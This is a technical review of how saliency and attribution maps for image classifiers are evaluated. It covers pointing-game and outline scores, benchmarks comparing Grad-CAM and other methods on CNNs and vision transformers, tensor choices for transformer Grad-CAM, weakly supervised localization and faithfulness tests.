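All these scores rest on the assumption that the model's evidence lies on the labelled object. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway. Suppose the road contributes 8 points to the "car" score and the car contributes 2, and a map shows these contributions exactly. Its brightest pixel is on the road, so it misses in the pointing game, and its energy score is 0.2. A map that coloured in only the car would get a perfect score, but an engineer who trusted it would not learn that the model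 relies on the road.

Cai and Abhayaratne (2025) note in *Region-CAM* that methods designed to explain a model may highlight the background or other objects, so they are less suitable for outlining the labelled object. A low score for overlap with that object can therefore mean that the map is wrong or that the model uses an unexpected cue. A high score is also ambiguous, because an activation over a car may be a response to the road beside it.

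### Thirteen methods on eight networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark from August 2026, compares 13 attribution methods on eight networks. It uses 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects, and the methods explain whichever class each network predicts. The benchmark takes the absolute value at every pixel before scoring an attribution map, so evidence against the class counts the same as evidence for it.

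The networks include ResNet-50 and the standard transformer ViT-B/16. Swin-B restricts attention to windows, PVT-v2 shrinks the grid of keys and values, MaxViT-S alternates between local and global attention, and MobileViT-v2 combines attention with convolutions. The two EfficientViT models use linear attention, which omits the usual softmax and needs less computation.

The table compares Grad-CAM with two methods that add noise to a photograph several times and calculate each pixel's gradient each time. SmoothGrad averages these gradients, while VarGrad measures how much they vary. "Box" refers to the pointing game, and "outline" refers to the energy-based score.

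| Network | Grad-CAM, box | SmoothGrad, box | VarGrad, box | Grad-CAM, outline | SmoothGrad, outline | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
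| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Chance | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

In the pointing game, Grad-CAM had or shared the best score on five of the eight networks. But the boxes marking the objects cover 59 percent of the image on average, so a random point usually scores a hit. The objects' outlines cover only 18 percent. The benchmark includes outline scores only for gradient and CAM methods, and none of these scored above 0.60 on any network. With outlines, Grad-CAM beat VarGrad on three networks, tied on two and lost on three.

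Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B fell from perfect to 0.51 with outlines, so about half of the map's energy lay outside the object. This is still well above chance, since for an object of average size, the map was nearly five times as bright on the object as elsewhere.

Some of the loss comes from upsampling, which lowers a coarse map's score even when every cell is right. Suppose an object fills 3×3 cells of a 7×7 grid, about 18 percent of the image, and the map marks exactly those cells. Bilinear interpolation, the usual method, spreads some brightness across the object's border and lowers the energy score to 0.84.

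A method that did well on one network did not necessarily do well on another. The rank correlation between the methods' pointing scores averaged 0.35 across pairs of networks and was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. The networks also differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so architecture may not explain all these differences.

The scores may also be less precise than scores from 1,000 photographs would be. All 33 pointing scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02, as they would be if each were computed from 50 photographs. A score near 0.6 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 50 photographs, compared with 1.5 points with 1,000.

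### Stable maps with little information

Attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers, applies only to ViT-B/16 in this benchmark. It scored 0.64 in the pointing game, barely above chance, but was the most stable method. The benchmark measures stability by changing a photograph slightly and recording how much the map changes, so lower scores are better. Rollout scored 0.09, compared with 1.94 for Grad-CAM on the same network.

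Rollout's maps were nearly flat, which helps explain both results. If a method produced the same map for every photograph, it would be perfectly stable, but viewers would learn nothing about the model from it. Stability helps rule out methods whose maps change erratically, but it is not evidence that a map is right.

Grad-CAM++ was one of the erratic methods, with an average of 17.18 on ViT-B/16. It weights each position by a ratio of derivatives:

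$$\alpha=\frac{D_2}{2D_2+T}$$

$D_2$ is the second derivative of the class score with respect to the activation at that position, and $T$ is a sum of terms that involve the third derivative. If $D_2=1$, changing $T$ from −1.9 to −1.99 raises the weight from 10 to 100. The benchmark's explanation for the instability is that global attention lets terms from all over the image enter $T$ and bring the denominator close to zero. On Swin-B, which uses local attention, Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM were about equally stable.

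A few photographs dominate the average for Grad-CAM++. In a repeat with 100 photographs, its median was 2.03 and its worst value was 523. The repeat also used different code for Grad-CAM, whose average on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 to 0.27. Two implementations with the same name can therefore differ more than two different methods do.

### A blob that ignores the photograph

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, September 2026) reports a related comparison. All four researchers also worked on the August benchmark, and most of the scores for existing methods are identical in both, so the two studies are not independent. One exception is GradientSHAP's score on EfficientViT-B1, which is 0.86 in the benchmark and 0.64 in *HiLRP*.

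Both report that Grad-CAM scored 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, below the 0.61 for a random point. That gap could easily be chance, because Nishankar and colleagues used 100 photographs for their full comparison. The drop from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 is far too large to be chance. Grad-CAM's outline score on EfficientViT-B2 was 0.27, above the chance level of 0.18.

The studies disagree about the cause. Nishankar and colleagues write that linear attention leaves no final spatial feature map for Grad-CAM to use. *Does Explainability Transfer?* reports finding a 7×7 map like Swin's in the network. It suggests instead that linear attention flattens the map by letting every position draw on the whole image. In 20 photographs, the activations varied about half as much across the grid as Swin's did. Access to the whole image can't be the full explanation, though, because positions in ViT-B/16 also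 have it and Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on that model.

Nishankar and colleagues also tested a fixed Gaussian blob in the centre of every image. It got the maximum score in the pointing game without using the photograph or the network. It also had the highest overlap and average precision of all the maps they compared, including those from their own method.

Large boxes explain this result. Any box more than half as wide and more than half as tall as the image must contain the image's centre, and a box with the same proportions as the image that covers 59 percent of its area is about 77 percent as wide and as tall. A high pointing score on these photographs is therefore weak evidence that a method can even find objects.

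The study's own method, HiLRP, extends LRP to transformers that shrink their grids or restrict attention. It sorts the network's operations into four types and gives each type a rule for passing the class score back towards the pixels without changing the total. The values in the final map should then add up to the class score, which can be checked without marked objects.

An earlier version of LRP for transformers failed this check on all five networks tested. Its values added up to 3.08 times the class score on Swin-B and to zero on the other four. Yet its pointing scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.98. A map with +5 on a dog and −5 on the grass also adds up to zero, but its highest value is on the dog, so the pointing game counts it as a hit. HiLRP's values added up to between 13 and 77 percent of the class score, which is closer but still not exact.

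Nishankar and colleagues also compared the maps with Shapley values. A segment's Shapley value is estimated by adding the image's segments in many random orders and averaging how much that segment changes the output. On EfficientViT-B2, the rank correlation with Shapley values was 0.42 for HiLRP and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. On a small Swin model, it was 0.53 for HiLRP and 0.52 for Grad-CAM. The Shapley comparison is better evidence than the pointing score that Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT, because it measures effects on the output, while the pointing score assumes that the model relies on the marked object.

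### Which tensor a transformer's Grad-CAM uses

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, where it usually uses the last grid of feature maps. A transformer has no single equivalent. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six possible tensors in each layer, including the normalized tokens, the attention weights and the MLP output. For each tensor, one can compute Grad-CAM's weights from the gradients of either the patch tokens or the classification token. Across the 12 layers of ViT-B/16, this gives 144 possible maps for the same photograph and class.

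Wall and colleagues drew these maps for a photograph of a terrier. Some were bright on the dog, while others were bright on its surroundings, almost as if inverted. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer. Researchers who don't report how they chose a map could have picked the most convincing one, even unintentionally, and readers couldn't tell.

For their audit, published in August 2026, Wall and colleagues read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a variant to transformers:

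| What the paper cited for its method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
| A version for transformers that it used, or its own justification | 26 |
| A version for transformers, without stating that it used it | 18 |
| Only a software library | 17 |
| Nothing | 13 |

These figures count citations. They do not directly show how many papers left out the tensor, because a paper can cite the original Grad-CAM and still describe its own procedure fully. Wall and colleagues closely examined the procedures of 13 methods, chosen because their papers gave the most detail. Five of the 13 still did not clearly identify the tensor, and three did not make clear how they handled tokens that belong to no patch. Omissions are probably more common in the other papers.

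Whether a map can support a claim about location depends on which tensor it is computed from. A standard transformer computes the class score from the classification token alone, so the patch tokens have no effect on the score after the last layer. Their gradients there are zero, and a map that uses those gradients is blank. Attention weights leave out what the patch tokens contain. The tokens entering an attention layer do affect the score. Attention has already mixed the tokens that enter every layer after the first, so Wall and colleagues' description of these tokens as free of context from other patches is true only in the first layer.

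A mistake in token handling can shift the whole map. ViT-B/16 has 196 patch tokens in a 14×14 grid, preceded by a classification token. If the code drops the last token instead of the classification token, 196 tokens still remain, but every patch value moves one cell to the right, and values from the right edge reappear at the left edge one row lower. In a model with four registers after the classification token, keeping all five extra tokens would shift the map by five cells.

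In models that combine images and text, a layer where words attend to image patches outputs one vector per word, so its output can't be arranged as an image. The attention weights still have one value per patch, but each value relates that patch to a particular word. A map for "dog" may therefore differ from a map for "brown" in the same caption.

Of the 175 papers, 135 used Grad-CAM only for illustration. Another 23 used it as part of a larger system, for example to choose which patches to mask, so an unclear procedure could also affect their results.

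### Locating objects without marked boxes

A separate line of research, called weakly supervised object localization, uses class activation maps to find objects after training a classifier only on image labels. Zhou and colleagues' CAM is often the baseline. Later researchers tried to make the maps cover whole objects, for example by hiding the brightest region during training so that the network had to use other parts.

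In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) found that much of the reported progress came from unfair comparisons. Researchers were using marked boxes to choose settings and models, although the task was supposed to be done without them. Choe and colleagues gave every method the same small set of marked images for this purpose, separate from the test images. Under these rules, the five most recent methods made no major improvement over CAM. Training directly on the few marked images worked better than any of them.

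*MinMaxCAM* (Wang, Oramasr and Tuytelaars, 2021) lists these results in detail. The main score counts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box exceeds 0.5, using the brightness threshold that works best for each method. On ImageNet, CAM scored 61.1 percent with VGG-16 and 64.2 percent with ResNet-50. The five newer methods ranged from 2.5 points worse than CAM to 1.0 point better.

The longer version of the study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), argues that image labels alone do not define the task well enough to solve it. If every photograph labelled "car" also shows a road, the labels don't indicate which of the two is the car, and a classifier can use either one and be right every time.

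Choosing settings without boxes is still difficult. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) found that localization became significantly worse when they selected models using only class labels and set the brightness threshold from the image itself. Automatically generated boxes restored most of the lost performance.

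Changing the classifier can also improve localization. Wang and colleagues adjusted the final layer's weights so the maps would cover more of the object and less of the background. This raised the localization score for VGG-16 on birds from 71.1 to 83.9 percent. The new maps may describe the adjusted classifier correctly, but they do not show that the original maps misdescribed the original classifier.

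### Do larger receptive fields give better maps?

Some recent convolutional networks use much larger filters than ResNet, which usually widens their effective receptive fields. In *CAM Back Again*, Yasuki and Taki (2024) tested whether these wider fields explain the networks' better object localization. They compared ConvNeXt (7×7 filters), RepLKNet (filters up to 31×31) and SLaK (filters 51 or more positions long).

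The best RepLKNet located 91.0 percent of birds with plain CAM, compared with 73.2 percent for ResNet-50. Across all the networks, those with larger receptive fields tended to score higher, but this did not hold within every family. Among the RepLKNets, higher-scoring models tended to have smaller fields. Some ConvNeXt and SLaK models scored about the same as ResNet-50 despite having much larger fields. Yasuki and Taki conclude that field size is unlikely to be the main cause of the improvement. They attribute it to the architecture, which they say produces feature maps that cover more of the object.

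A good localization score shows little about which features the model used as evidence for a class. One test used separate maps from the channels with positive weights for the class, which raise its score, and the channels with negative weights, which lower it. In ConvNeXt, the positive maps located 67.3 percent of the birds and the negative maps located 66.6 percent.

Second, their highest score, 93.6 percent, came from a map of the main pattern in RepLKNet's activations, computed without the class score. EigenCAM, which works in much the same way, did no better than an evenly coloured image on the masked VGG. A map can locate birds very well without containing any information about which activations the classifier uses.

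### Why faithfulness correlation did not separate the methods

The August benchmark also included faithfulness correlation, a common test that doesn't need marked objects. It changes a random set of pixels, records the change in the output, and repeats this with other sets. If the map is right, the output should change most for the sets with the highest map values:

$$\rho=\operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{p\in S}M(p),\ f(x)-f(x_S)\Big)$$

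$S$ is the set of changed pixels, $f(x)$ is the output for the original photograph, and $f(x_S)$ is the output after the change. The benchmark used 20 sets of 224 pixels per photograph.

The averages for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no reliable difference between the methods (p = 0.57). Nishankar and colleagues attribute these results to the networks' robustness to masking. If covering an important region hardly changes the output, the map has little to predict. Shi, Yu and Yang found that a transformer kept its accuracy with more than half of its patches masked, which supports this explanation.

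The size and choice of the sets probably matter at least as much. In a 224×224 image, 224 pixels are less than half a percent of the image. If the object covers 18 percent of the image, a random set usually contains about 40 object pixels, give or take 6. All the sets therefore cover nearly the same amount of the object, so the map's total and the output should differ little between them.

A correlation calculated from only 20 sets is also very noisy. When two quantities are unrelated, correlations calculated from 20 pairs have a standard deviation of about 0.23. The typical standard deviation between photographs in the benchmark was also 0.23, so the individual scores varied about as much as they would by chance.

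Masking can tell methods apart when it removes larger areas in a deliberate order. Su and Luo removed all 196 patches of a transformer's input one at a time, once starting with the highest-ranked and once with the lowest-ranked. If a map is good, the output should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. On ImageNet, the difference between the two curves was 0.38 for BiCAM and 0.27 for attention rollout. Su and Luo replaced the removed patches with black squares, and these unfamiliar inputs may have affected the exact values. Still, the test distinguished methods on the kind of network where faithfulness correlation had not.

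### A better set of tests

Photographs with several objects away from the centre would make the pointing game harder to pass by accident. Researchers could request a map for each object in turn, and a fixed central blob would miss them. They should also report the scores of the blob and a random point, so that readers can see how much a method improves on them.

Some photographs should also have evidence outside the object. For the car classifier, a test could show the same car on a highway and on grass, and different cars on the same highway. If the prediction depends on the highway, the correct map is bright on the road and should score well. More generally, a test can measure how much the output changes when each region's content changes, and compare the map with those effects instead of the object's outline. Replacing regions with natural content would avoid the black squares that complicate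 most masking tests.

That comparison covers the whole path from pixels to output, so a poor result would not show which step failed. To test the steps separately, researchers can change the pixels under a bright cell and measure the activation, then edit the activation and measure the output. They can also use a network with disconnected regions, such as DiFull, where the correct answer for part of the image is certain. Finally, they can randomize the network's weights, since a map that hardly changes afterwards cannot depend much on what the network learned.

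Reports of these tests should state the layer, the tensor, how extra tokens were treated, the software, and the number of photographs used for each score. Computing time is a fairly small obstacle, even for the slowest method in the August benchmark, which covers one square after another. It took 11 seconds per photograph, compared with 0.03 for Grad-CAM, but at that speed 1,000 photographs take about three hours on a single graphics processor.
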